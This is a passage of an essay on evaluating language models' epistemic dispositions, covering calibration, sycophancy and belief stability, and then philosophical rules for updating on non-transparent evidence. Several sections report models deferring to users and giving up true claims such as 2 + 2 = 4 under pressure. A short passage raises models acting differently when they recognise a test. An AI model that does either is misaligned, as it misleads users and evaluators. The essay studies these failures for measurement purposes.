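An evaluator measuring a model's disposition has to decide which runs count, even with thousands of them. Siscoe raised this problem for reliabilism with the example of a street lamp seen at night.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives a dose for a child, and the dose agrees with the leaflet in its context. We want to know whether a reliable disposition to follow sources produced the answer, and we call a disposition reliable if it succeeds at least 80% of the time. The hospital's invented records show how often the sources supported the model's answers:

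| Description of the case | Supported answers | Rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% | Reliable |
| This model on medical questions | 700 of 1,000 | 70% | Unreliable |
| This model on medical questions, with the hospital's prompt | 186 of 200 | 93% | Reliable |
| This model on children's doses, with the hospital's prompt | 12 of 20 | 60% | Unreliable |

All four descriptions fit the answer about the child, and all four rates are correct. More data would make each rate more precise, but we still wouldn't know which one to use. Narrow descriptions seem more relevant, but they leave fewer cases. With only 20 answers about children's doses, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The narrowest description fixes the exact text and the random draws, so the model always gives the same answer. Its rate is 0% or 100%, and we would call the disposition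 reliable if and only if that one answer succeeds.

An evaluator can sensibly keep dividing the cases until further divisions no longer change the rate, but can't try every division. For example, a model might do worse on questions with spelling mistakes, and nobody may have thought to separate those questions.

Alternatively, the purpose of the evaluation can determine which rate to use. A hospital deciding whether to install the chatbot should use the rate for medical questions with its own prompt, while a nurse about to treat a child should use the rate for children's doses. This works well for decisions, but less well for a theory on which a particular answer simply is or isn't rationally held, because the hospital and the nurse could reach opposite verdicts on the same answer and both be right.

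A model's name may not refer to the same system for long. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that companies' updates can change both a model's answers and its calibration, and limits its conclusions to particular versions on particular dates.

### Right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that are easy for people. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

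The picture shows how many mugs are steaming, so if the context counts as evidence, a model that gives the wrong count has failed to follow the evidence. The test therefore measures the disposition to follow the evidence better than a trivia quiz does, since a model can pass a quiz from memory.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a strict measure that required them to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. They scored 100% on a lenient measure that gives credit for succeeding at least once in four tries, so they had the ability but sometimes failed to use it. Across twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lenient score was never below 98.5%, while the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

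A score from single tries can't show whether a model lacks some particular ability or is prone to lapses on any question. A model that scores 97% might fail the same three questions in every hundred each time, and would then answer the other 97 correctly on all four of four tries. Or it might have a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, and would then answer only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, correctly on all four.

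Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A single verdict on a model's reliability would therefore hide a difference between pictures and text. Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so 85.8% doesn't measure how well the best models handle easy questions in general.

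### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out true. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the claims to which it gives a confidence of 0.7 are true, and the same holds at every other level. To measure the departure from this ideal, researchers sort claims into bands by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

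ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − t_b|

Here, n_b is the number of claims in band b, N is the total number of claims, c_b is the average confidence in the band, and t_b is the share of the band's claims that turned out true.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, applied the measure to research mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. They then removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model settled nine of these, with computer-checked proofs.

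| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share settled | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

The contributions add up to about 0.51, which is very poor. By its own figures, the model should have settled about 54 problems, but it settled nine. The figures did carry information, because if we pick at random one problem that it settled and one that it didn't, there is a 71% chance that it gave the settled problem the higher figure. Nine successes are not many to base this on, especially as five of them came from two groups of linked problems.

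A model that ignored the problems and gave each one a chance of 9/87, or 0.103, would have an expected calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.093, far better than the real model's 0.351, but its estimates would be useless for choosing a problem to work on.

The same can happen in the museum case. With the earlier figures, half of all museums open on Mondays, so a model that always states a confidence of 0.5 without reading the page is perfectly calibrated over all museums. But 80% of the museums whose pages list Monday are open then, so the model is badly underconfident about those. Calibration is always relative to a class of cases, and a model can be perfectly calibrated over a wide class while ignoring evidence that distinguishes the cases within it.

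In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this sort of model as a baseline. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence is calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models scored worse. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical scenarios and the exact wording of books, but slightly underconfident about facts it had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

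*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a way to narrow the class to a single question. The model states its chance of answering correctly, and the evaluator compares this with the share of correct answers over repeated samples. This comparison would expose a model that states the same confidence for every question. But if a model always gives the same answer to a question, the share is either 0 or 1, and the model is penalized for stating any chance in between. A model that states 0.8 because the museum's page might be out of date would lose points for following its evidence. With the narrowest class, the verdict again depends only on whether the answer is true.

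Recent models vary widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under clean conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging the age of a text's author. In five of them, stated confidence was either uninformative or misleading about whether an answer was right. Average confidence differed so much between models that a stated confidence was mainly a sign of which model had produced it.

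### The same answer before new evidence

A model's current confidence also doesn't show how it will respond to new evidence. Li and colleagues tested this in their coin experiments, which compared full lists of tosses with totals. They took cases in which a model gave nearly the same chance of heads after a list of 64 tosses as after the totals for 64 tosses, then added the same 16 new tosses to both.

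If half of the 64 tosses were heads, an ideal reasoner's estimate should fall from 0.50 to 0.45 when four of the new tosses are heads and rise to 0.55 when twelve are. In four of the six models examined this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the totals as after the list. In Qwen3.8 27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the totals.

Only Qwen3 32B responded equally, and by the correct amount, to the list of tosses and to the totals. But when the researchers asked it how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, instead of the chance of heads on the next one, it gave the totals as much weight as a list of about five times as many tosses. An evaluator who asked only one of these questions would have reached the wrong conclusion about how the model handles the other.

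To put a number on how firmly a model holds an answer, Li and colleagues varied the old and new tosses separately and calculated

w = m × a / S

where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate follows the share of heads in the old tosses, and S is how strongly it follows the share in the new ones. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal reasoner has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the model's estimate is correct, which makes w a measure of responsiveness and not of accuracy.

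The newest commercial models did better, although the researchers could study only their replies. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the totals a weight near 64. GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the list. Reasoning may explain Opus's good result, since Opus always reasons before answering and written counts had already corrected the weights in open models.

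### Disagreement as evidence and as pressure

Sycophancy is flattering users or agreeing with them excessively. It is hard to measure because a model that changes its answer after a user disagrees may just be learning from the user.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that a museum opens on Mondays, and a tourist tells it, "I think it's closed then." The remark is evidence that the museum is closed if tourists make it more often when museums are closed. If they make it 60% of the time when a museum is closed and 30% when it is open, the odds that the museum is open fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which is a credence of 0.67. If the tourist then repeats the remark more angrily without having learned anything, the credence should stay at 0.67. A model that treats each repetition as new evidence will lower its credence to 0.50 and then to 0.33, and will then answer "No" because the tourist was persistent.

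An evaluator can therefore separate evidence from pressure by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The model's answer should depend on whether the tourist is standing at the museum's door or guessing from home, but not on whether the tourist is polite, annoyed or threatening to leave.

It is harder to judge how a model should respond to "Are you sure?" If a tester asks this after every answer, the question gives no information about whether the answer is right, but the conversation may not show that the tester always asks. If real users ask it more often after wrong answers, a small drop in the model's confidence is reasonable.

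*BASIL* separates evidence from deference by changing who holds an opinion. A model first estimates how likely an outcome is, given some evidence. The researchers then add that either a named stranger or the user expects the outcome. The questions concern how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether a custom is acceptable in a given country. The table shows how far each opinion moved the model's log odds.

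| Model | Adding a stranger's opinion | Replacing the stranger with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A change of 1.16 multiplies the odds by about 3.2, and a change of 0.07 by about 1.07. The large differences for the small Llama models look like deference, because the prompts gave no reason to think the user knew more than a stranger. Users sometimes do know more, so a difference isn't always a fault. The comparison may also miss some sycophancy. As the paper acknowledges, mentioning only one supporter hints at what the user thinks, so part of GPT-4o mini's response to strangers could be sycophancy towards the user.

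The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers that came closest to Bayes' rule. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of the stranger's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. Much of the model's deference had spread to strangers, so the first figure alone overstates how much training reduced it.

*BASIL* also reports how the user's opinion changed a model's distance from the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. Agreeing with the user generally increased the error if the model had moved too far before it received the opinion, and usually reduced it if the model had moved too little. The first result is mostly arithmetic, since an estimate that is already too high gets worse if it rises. The second shows why a smaller error need not mean a better disposition. The user's opinion happened to move the estimate toward the right figure, and would have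 moved it just as much if that had been the wrong direction.

Li and colleagues tested whether models take a source's track record into account. They gave models a source's estimate of the chance that a coin lands heads, and said the source had been right either 95% or 55% of the time. A good reasoner would discount the less reliable source from the start and abandon either source's estimate once enough tosses contradicted it. Only one of six models, Qwen3 32B, did both.

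### Holding on to a belief

A model might resist pressure because a belief fits well with the rest of what it accepts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief H as

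stability(H) = (number of claims x for which P(H | x) > t) / (number of claims x)

where x covers the other claims that the model doesn't disbelieve and t is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such claims and H stays above the threshold given 170 of them, its stability is 0.85. They estimated the probabilities with probes on the internal states of 12 open models. Beliefs about the locations of cities had a typical stability of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for beliefs about the uses of medicines.

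They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 12 of the 36, and in one of those 12 the more stable belief moved more. The measure also counts a model as moving if it becomes surer of its answer. The evidence that stability predicts resistance is therefore suggestive at best.

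Stability is also not always good. "The museum opens on Mondays" should lose support when a model is told that the museum's page is three years old, but a model that kept the belief would get a higher stability score. Dies and colleagues accept that an incorrect belief that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable, and they don't recommend training models to raise the score.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, avoided this difficulty by using challenges that contained no specific evidence against the belief. They tried to get models to accept five false claims, including that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. Over twenty turns, a user might argue that partners should share their beliefs, or that the model has no real knowledge because its answers are only statistical products of its training. They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight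 successors in February 2026. Every model at some point accepted a false claim or withdrew its judgement about the corresponding true claim. The newer models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were better at resisting appeals to friendship but gave way to philosophical arguments about their training.

Appeals to friendship are pure pressure. The argument about training is closer to the warning Lobelia received, because it casts doubt on the model's reasoning. But it applies equally to everything the model believes, and its premises are much less certain than 2 + 2 = 4. A reasonable reply is to stand by the sum and conclude that the argument must contain a mistake, even if the model can't find it.

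The result is less damning than it sounds, because each model had 100 opportunities to give in on each claim. Each conversation had twenty turns, and Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in at a turn if it did so in any of five runs. A model with an independent 1% chance of giving in at each opportunity would do so at least once 63% of the time. The experiment shows that a persistent user can sometimes make these models abandon a basic belief, but it does not measure how strongly they tend to do so.

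### Dispositions that fit the same results

Several dispositions could also explain why the models gave in. Sokol and colleagues mention accommodating the user, following instructions, losing track of commitments and reasoning from a supposition. They excluded explicitly hypothetical answers, but a model can reason from a supposition without labelling its answer hypothetical. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described ships that recede without dipping below the horizon. That description could have come from a convinced believer or from someone telling a story.

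Controlled changes can rule out some explanations, but never all of them. The four museum cases separate the four dispositions in the table, but a model that follows the longest document would pass every case if the museum's page were always the longest. The evaluator could add a case with a very long forum post, but a rule based on formatting might still fit the results. We usually, and reasonably, prefer the simplest disposition that fits, but training doesn't guarantee that the model has it.

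Training on similar material makes this problem worse. Sokol and colleagues cite documentation of artificial conversations used to train Claude Opus 4.7 to withstand pushback from users. A model trained this way might have learned to weigh disagreement properly, or it might only have learned to stand firm when it recognises a familiar kind of pushback. Tests that use familiar challenges can't distinguish these dispositions, so the researchers recommend testing with new kinds of challenge and on claims that training didn't cover.

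A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a letter and a percentage in a fixed data format, which few tourists would request. If that format made a model more cautious, a tourist could infer very little from its good calibration. An evaluator can present the same evidence once as an exam question and once as an ordinary message. If the answers differ, the model responds to the form of the question. Matching answers are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the ordinary version may still contain signs of a test that the evaluator overlooked.

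The model may therefore have different success rates in a test and in ordinary use, like the hospital's chatbot with and without its prompt. Here the tourist clearly needs the rate for ordinary use. But to estimate it directly, an evaluator would have to use conversations that nobody had set up as tests, and most of those have no record of what the evidence supported.

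## How to update when the evidence is not transparent

Error rates matter to a reasoner as well as to its evaluators, because a reasoner that sometimes mistakes its evidence will sometimes conditionalize on the wrong proposition. Philosophers have worked out what such a reasoner should do, mainly by studying an example of Williamson's in which someone glances at a distant clock that has a hand but no marks.

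### A clock with three positions

From a glance at the clock, the viewer learns roughly where the hand is pointing, and exactly what they learn depends on the hand's position. Schultheis gives an example in *Accurate Updating*. If the clock reads 4:05, the viewer learns only that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06, and if it reads 4:06, only that it is between 4:05 and 4:07.

We can shrink the clock to three positions in a row, each with a prior probability of 1/3. A glance can tell position 1 from position 3, but it can't tell either of them from position 2. The viewer's evidence is then

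E(1) = {1, 2}

E(2) = {1, 2, 3}

E(3) = {2, 3}

This evidence isn't transparent, because a viewer whose evidence is {1, 2} can't rule out position 2, where the evidence would be {1, 2, 3}. The table shows the credences that conditionalization gives.

| Position of the hand | Credence in 1 | Credence in 2 | Credence in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
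| Average | 5/18 | 4/9 | 5/18 |

On average, the credence in position 2 rises from 1/3 to 4/9. It rises because position 2 is the only one that the evidence never rules out. The viewer could have worked out before looking that this credence would rise on average and would never fall.

Transparent evidence can't have this effect. If the glance showed only whether the hand was at 1, the credence in position 2 would fall to 0 a third of the time and otherwise rise to 1/2, which averages 1/3. Philosophers call the requirement that a credence equal its expected future value "reflection". It is the same as the martingale property, which researchers have also used to test models.

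### Planning to fool oneself

Someone who can foresee a rise in their confidence can also arrange it. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, imagines a person who wants to believe they are popular, whether or not they are. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, retells the example with three cups and a ball.

The person starts with a credence of 1/3 in being popular. A friend who knows the truth puts the ball under cup 2 if the person is popular. Otherwise, the friend tosses a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then lifts an empty cup other than cup 2. Whether the person learns only that cup 1 is empty or only that cup 3 is empty, conditionalization raises their credence that the ball is under cup 2, and so that they are popular, to 1/2. Each further round doubles the odds, taking the credence to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. With enough rounds, the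 person can become as confident as they like that they are popular, even if they are not.

The trick fails if the evidence includes which cup the friend chose to lift. The friend lifts cup 1 half the time when the ball is under cup 2, but every time when it is under cup 3. Conditionalizing on "my friend lifted cup 1" therefore leaves the credence in cup 2 at 1/3. But an externalist about evidence allows that someone could learn that cup 1 is empty without learning that they have learned it. Conditionalizing on just that evidence gives a credence of 1/2 in cup 2.

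In the doctoral thesis *Access and anticipation*, Salow (2015) argues that nobody can bias their own inquiry on purpose in this way, because we have to allow for any bias we know about when we weigh the evidence it produced. Salow concludes that facts about what our evidence includes and leaves out must themselves be part of our evidence. This makes evidence transparent, so externalism is false.

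Gallow agrees that the cup trick is self-delusion, but thinks the externalist can avoid it by giving up conditionalization instead. A defender of conditionalization might reply, using an idea from the philosopher Adam Elga, that we shouldn't defer to our later selves until we have told them what their evidence is. In the cup case, a later self who was told this would return to 1/3. Gallow answers that the later self doesn't need to be told. Conditionalization gives 1/2 whichever cup turned out to be empty, so the later self can be certain that 1/2 is the right credence.

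That answer works less well for the clock. A viewer whose evidence is {1, 2} doesn't know whether their evidence is {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3}, and so doesn't know whether the right credence in position 2 is 1/2 or 1/3. The case against combining externalism with conditionalization is therefore strongest if situations like the one with the cups can occur. Gallow thinks it would be implausible to accept that evidence can be non-transparent in general but deny that it could be in those situations.

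Salow has since proposed a compromise in *Elusive Externalism*, on which evidence can fail to be transparent, but never in a way that lets rational agents suspect this of their own evidence. If that is right, nobody could rationally plan a rise like the one with the cups. The proposal fits language models badly, since researchers can measure how often a model mistakes its own words for the user's, and someone could tell the model the result.

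### The most accurate rule

Many philosophers want to justify rules for updating by their accuracy. To compare rules on the clock, we can use the Brier score, adding the squared errors of the credences in the three positions. The expected score of a rule is

expected score = Σ P(w) × Σ (c_w(x) − t_w(x))²

Here P(w) is the prior probability that the hand is at w, and c_w(x) is the credence the rule assigns to position x when the hand is at w. The truth value t_w(x) is 1 if x is the hand's position and 0 otherwise. Expected accuracy is highest when the expected score is lowest.

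A viewer who never updates scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.667, wherever the hand is. Conditionalization scores 0.5 at positions 1 and 3 and 0.667 at position 2, an average of 0.556. This is an improvement, but another rule does much better:

new credence in H = P(H | my evidence is E)

Schultheis calls this rule metaconditionalization. Under it, the viewer conditionalizes on the claim that the evidence is E, rather than on E itself. The evidence is {1, 2} only when the hand is at 1, so a viewer with that evidence should become certain that the hand is at 1. The viewer should also become certain of the correct position in the other two cases, so the rule gets a perfect score of 0.

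The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield proved that this result is general. Among all rules that assign credences according to the agent's evidence, metaconditionalization has the best expected accuracy. When evidence is transparent, E is equivalent to the claim that one's evidence is E, so the two rules give the same credences and conditionalization is best, as Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had already shown. When evidence isn't transparent, the rules can give different credences, and externalists seem to have to give up either conditionalization or the view that the rational rule is the one with the best expected accuracy.

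A related rule, ur-prior conditionalization, requires that an agent's credences always come from conditionalizing one original prior on its total evidence. In *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Das (2018) points out that accuracy arguments for this rule depend on the assumption that it is rational, whatever one's experience, to be certain that one's evidence is always true and that one has perfect access to it. Externalists can't accept this assumption, and experiments on source memory suggest that it would be a bad one for language models.

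### Trying to follow a rule

The perfect score should make us suspicious, because metaconditionalization requires the viewer to be certain that the hand is at position 1 even though they can't tell it from position 2. The museum case is similar on Williamson's view of evidence, on which a model with an outdated page has weaker evidence than a model with a correct one. Metaconditionalization therefore requires the first model to become certain that its page is outdated, even though it has no way of telling.

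Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, note that in the clock example this rule amounts to "be certain of whatever is true". They also show that the problem remains even if we allow only rules that the viewer is sure to follow without error. A viewer who might mistake position 1 for position 2 can reliably follow a rule only if it gives the same credences at both. The same is true of positions 2 and 3, and so on around the clock. The only rules left give the same credences at every position, so the viewer would learn nothing from looking.

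They therefore evaluate a rule by what happens when someone tries to follow it. Suppose our viewer mistakes each position for each of its neighbours 10% of the time. The viewer is then right 90% of the time at positions 1 and 3, 80% at position 2, and 87% overall. Certainty in the wrong position scores 2, the worst possible, so trying to metaconditionalize has an expected score of 0.267. If the viewer confuses each pair of neighbours a third of the time, the expected score is 0.889, and the viewer would do better not to look at the clock.

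### Gallow's replacement rule

Gallow compares the viewer to someone in a room with a television screen and four buttons. The screen shows a number, and the person tries to press the matching button but sometimes hits the one beside it without noticing. Each button changes the person's credences in a fixed way. We can choose what each button does, but not which one the person hits.

A button should allow for the possibility that the person meant to press a different one. This gives the rule

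new credence in H = Σ P(H | the evidence is F) × P(the evidence is F | the agent responds as if to E)

The sum covers every body of evidence F the agent might have. The second factor is the probability that F is the agent's actual evidence, given the agent's response.

On the three-position clock with 10% errors, a viewer responds as if the hand were at 1 in 90% of the cases where it is at 1 and in 10% of the cases where it is at 2. Since the priors are equal, a viewer who responds this way should have credences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in positions 1, 2 and 3. A viewer who responds as if the hand were at 2 should have credences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The next table compares the rules' expected scores, taking into account the errors the viewer makes in trying to follow them.

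| Rule | No errors | Each neighbour 10% of the time | Each neighbour a third of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Conditionalize | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Metaconditionalize | 0 | 0.267 | 0.889 |
| Gallow's rule | 0 | 0.233 | 0.519 |

Gallow proves that no other plan available to such an agent has better expected accuracy, by the Brier score or any of a broad class of similar measures. The rule also satisfies reflection, so it never permits the cup trick. With 10% errors, for example, the average credence in position 2 is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3, which equals the prior of 1/3.

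The rule also agrees with older rules in the cases that suit them. For an agent that is certain to make no mistakes, it is the same as metaconditionalization. At the other extreme is someone who looks at a cloth in dim light and might confuse any of three colours with any other. If the cloth looks blue, the rule might give credences of 0.7 in blue, 0.2 in violet and 0.1 in green. The viewer doesn't become certain of anything, as in Richard Jeffrey's well-known rule for uncertain evidence.

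The rule covers only one kind of mistake, in which the agent gets one piece of evidence but responds as it had planned to respond to another. Gallow has no advice for an agent that might end up with credences it hadn't planned for any evidence. Gallow is also undecided about externalism, and the rule is not an argument for it.

### Plans that misfire

Isaacs and Russell start from the agent's plan and its errors, without first specifying what the evidence is. In one of their cases, a man is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. The man always recognises his friend, but if a stranger comes in, there is a 50% chance that he responds as if the stranger were the friend.

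The table compares the best plan with a plan to be certain when the friend arrives and stay at 1/2 when a stranger does, using the Brier score for the single claim that the person is his friend. The second plan rests on the thought, which seems natural, that he has conclusive evidence when the friend arrives and no useful evidence when a stranger does.

| What happens | Probability | Credence if he plans to conditionalize | Score | Credence on the best plan | Score |
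|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, and he responds as if to the friend | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.111 |
| Stranger, but he responds as if to the friend | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.444 |
| Stranger, and he responds as if to a stranger | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score | | | 0.313 | | 0.167 |

If he never looked at the door, he would stay at 1/2 and score 0.25, so planning to conditionalize on his evidence is worse than not updating at all. The best plan is also the reverse of what his evidence seemed to support. He should be less than certain that his friend has arrived when he has conclusive evidence of it, but certain that he sees a stranger when he responds as if he does, because he never responds that way by mistake.

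He can't reliably infer that he is looking at a stranger by noticing that he feels unsure, because Isaacs and Russell stipulate that his introspection is as unreliable as his eyesight. He can therefore mistake feeling unsure for feeling sure.

Their version of the clock is more favourable to conditionalization. The clock is round and has twelve positions, and the viewer is equally likely to respond as if the hand were at its true position or at either of the two beside it. The best plan is then to conditionalize on those three positions. Whether conditionalizing is a good plan depends on the pattern of errors, which externalism doesn't settle.

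An agent can also fail to reach a credence it aims for. In another of their cases, a woman's brother wants to get into a music school. Applicants like him get in 90% of the time if they win a certain competition, but her feelings affect the credence she ends up with. If she aims for 0.8 or more, she becomes certain that he will get in. If she aims for 0.2 or less, she becomes certain that he won't. If she aims for anything in between, she ends up at 0.5.

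When he wins the competition, her evidence supports 0.9, but aiming for 0.9 will make her certain. Certainty has an expected Brier score of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5 (lower is better), so she should aim for 0.9. But on the logarithmic score, being certain of a falsehood carries an infinite penalty, so she should stay at 0.5. The usual measures all agree about the clock and the café, but here the best plan depends on how much worse we think a confident mistake is than a hesitant answer.

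### Whether the dilemma is real

The distinction between following a rule and trying to follow it seems to help externalists. Schoenfield's theorem is about what happens when people follow metaconditionalization, and externalists can say that people who adopt it will often fail to follow it. Schultheis accepts this reply to the theorem but argues that the dilemma returns:

1. If an agent is certain to identify its evidence correctly, adopting a rule has the same result as following it, so metaconditionalization beats conditionalization whenever the two disagree.
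2. The expected score of adopting each rule changes continuously with the agent's credence that it will identify its evidence correctly.
3. So metaconditionalization still wins if the agent is slightly less than certain of that.

The full argument uses a variant of metaconditionalization in which the agent conditionalizes on the claim that its evidence is E and that it has identified that evidence correctly. In the clock example, this variant gives the same credences as the original.

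To calculate how reliable the viewer has to be, suppose the viewer is equally likely to confuse any two neighbours and is right with overall probability r. Certainty about the hand's position has an expected score of 2 × (1 − r), while conditionalization scores 0.556. The score for certainty is lower, and so better, if r is above about 0.72. Our viewer with 10% errors easily meets this threshold, but one who confuses each pair of neighbours a third of the time is right only 56% of the time and should prefer to conditionalize. Schultheis notes that in some versions of the clock, being right more than 50% of the time is enough.

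This is a strong argument against using accuracy to justify conditionalization for every fallible agent. Externalists could try to exclude agents who are fairly good at identifying their evidence, but Schultheis sees no principled reason to do so. The argument doesn't show that metaconditionalization is the best rule, and in the table Gallow's rule beats it whenever there are errors.

Schultheis also objects to that kind of rule. To show that a fallible agent should conditionalize on its own guess about its evidence, we have to assume that it can identify its guess. But externalists think that people can be wrong about what their guesses are too.

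Gallow's button example suggests an answer, because pressing a button changes the person's credences even if they don't know which one they pressed. Isaacs and Russell similarly treat the guess as an aid to calculation rather than a mental event that the agent has to recognise. If carrying out the plan leads to further mistakes, we should include them in the error rates. The answer is more convincing for a machine, whose designers can decide what each internal response leads to, than for a person, who has to remember and apply the rule.

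### A defence of planning to conditionalize

Another way out of the dilemma starts from the question of when someone has to carry out a plan. Zendejas Medina's *Just as Planned* describes a poker player who rightly thinks that raising is the best plan if they have the best hand. They do have the best hand, but the cards on the table and the other players' behaviour suggest otherwise. Nobody would say that rationality requires them to raise, because they haven't learned that their hand is the best.

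Metaconditionalization is a plan for what to believe if one's evidence is E. When evidence isn't transparent, an agent's evidence can be E without the agent having learned that it is, so the agent is in the same position as the poker player. A plan for what to believe if E is true doesn't have this problem, since anyone whose evidence is E has learned E. Zendejas Medina proves that the best plan of this kind is to conditionalize on E, whether or not the evidence is transparent.

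Suppose the plan specifies what to believe if the hand is at 1 or 2, and the two positions are equally likely. Conditionalization gives each position a credence of 1/2, which has an expected score of 0.5. Metaconditionalization gives certainty in position 1, which scores 0 if the hand is there and 2 if it isn't, an average of 1. Lower scores are better, so conditionalization does better here, although metaconditionalization had a perfect score before.

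The two calculations differ because the second includes the possibility that the hand is at 2. But if the hand were at 2, the viewer would have {1, 2, 3} as evidence and would be carrying out a different plan. Zendejas Medina accepts that the two approaches answer different questions, one about how best to respond to the fact that E is true and the other about how best to respond to having learned E. On this view, the first is the right question because support depends on the relation between E and the claim. The fact that it is raining doesn't support the claim that I have evidence about the weather, although my having learned that it is raining entails that claim.

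This is a good defence of the evidence-matching standard, which concerns what E supports. It is less useful to someone building a reasoner, who wants to know how well each plan will do in the situations where the reasoner will actually use it. It also does not remove the foreseeable rise from 1/3 to 4/9. Zendejas Medina sees Gallow's rule as part of a less idealized standard that accounts for fallibility, whereas the defence of conditionalization concerns an ideal reasoner that lacks only information.

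### Losing money by conditionalizing

The foreseeable rise can lose the viewer money. Suppose a viewer who plans to conditionalize will buy or sell any bet at the price that matches their credence. Before looking at the clock, their credence that the hand is at 2 is 1/3, so they sell a bookmaker a ticket for $6 that pays $18 if the hand is there. After the viewer looks, the bookmaker offers to sell the ticket back at whatever the viewer now thinks it is worth. If the hand is at 1 or 3, the viewer pays $9 and has lost $3. If it is at 2, the viewer pays $6 and breaks even.

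The viewer can lose money but can't gain any, and the bookmaker didn't need to see the clock. Philosophers call such a series of bets a diachronic Dutch book, and some have argued that we should conditionalize because doing so protects us from them. In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow shows that the theorems behind this argument assume that the possible pieces of evidence never overlap, but all three overlap in the clock example.

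According to the abstract of a talk by Das (Jowett Society, 2018), a plan for updating is immune to these bets if and only if it is both transparent and reflective. Roughly, a transparent plan leaves the agent certain of exactly what its evidence is, and a reflective one prevents inquiries that the agent expects to raise its credence. Das argues that externalists must accept that conditionalizing can violate at least one of these conditions.

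Gallow's rule is reflective but not transparent, so by this result it should be exploitable too. On the clock with 10% errors, a viewer who has responded as if the hand were at 2 is only 66% sure of having done so. A bookmaker who could see the viewer's credences would know the viewer had responded that way, and could buy a ticket from the viewer for 66 cents that pays a dollar if so, then collect the dollar.

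The first loss seems worse than the second. Before looking, the viewer could have predicted that they would never sell the ticket for more than they would later pay for it. In the second case, the bookmaker knows something about the viewer that the viewer doesn't, and anyone can lose money to a better-informed opponent. This gives externalists a reason to care more about reflection than about complete immunity.

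### Judging an output by the best available policy

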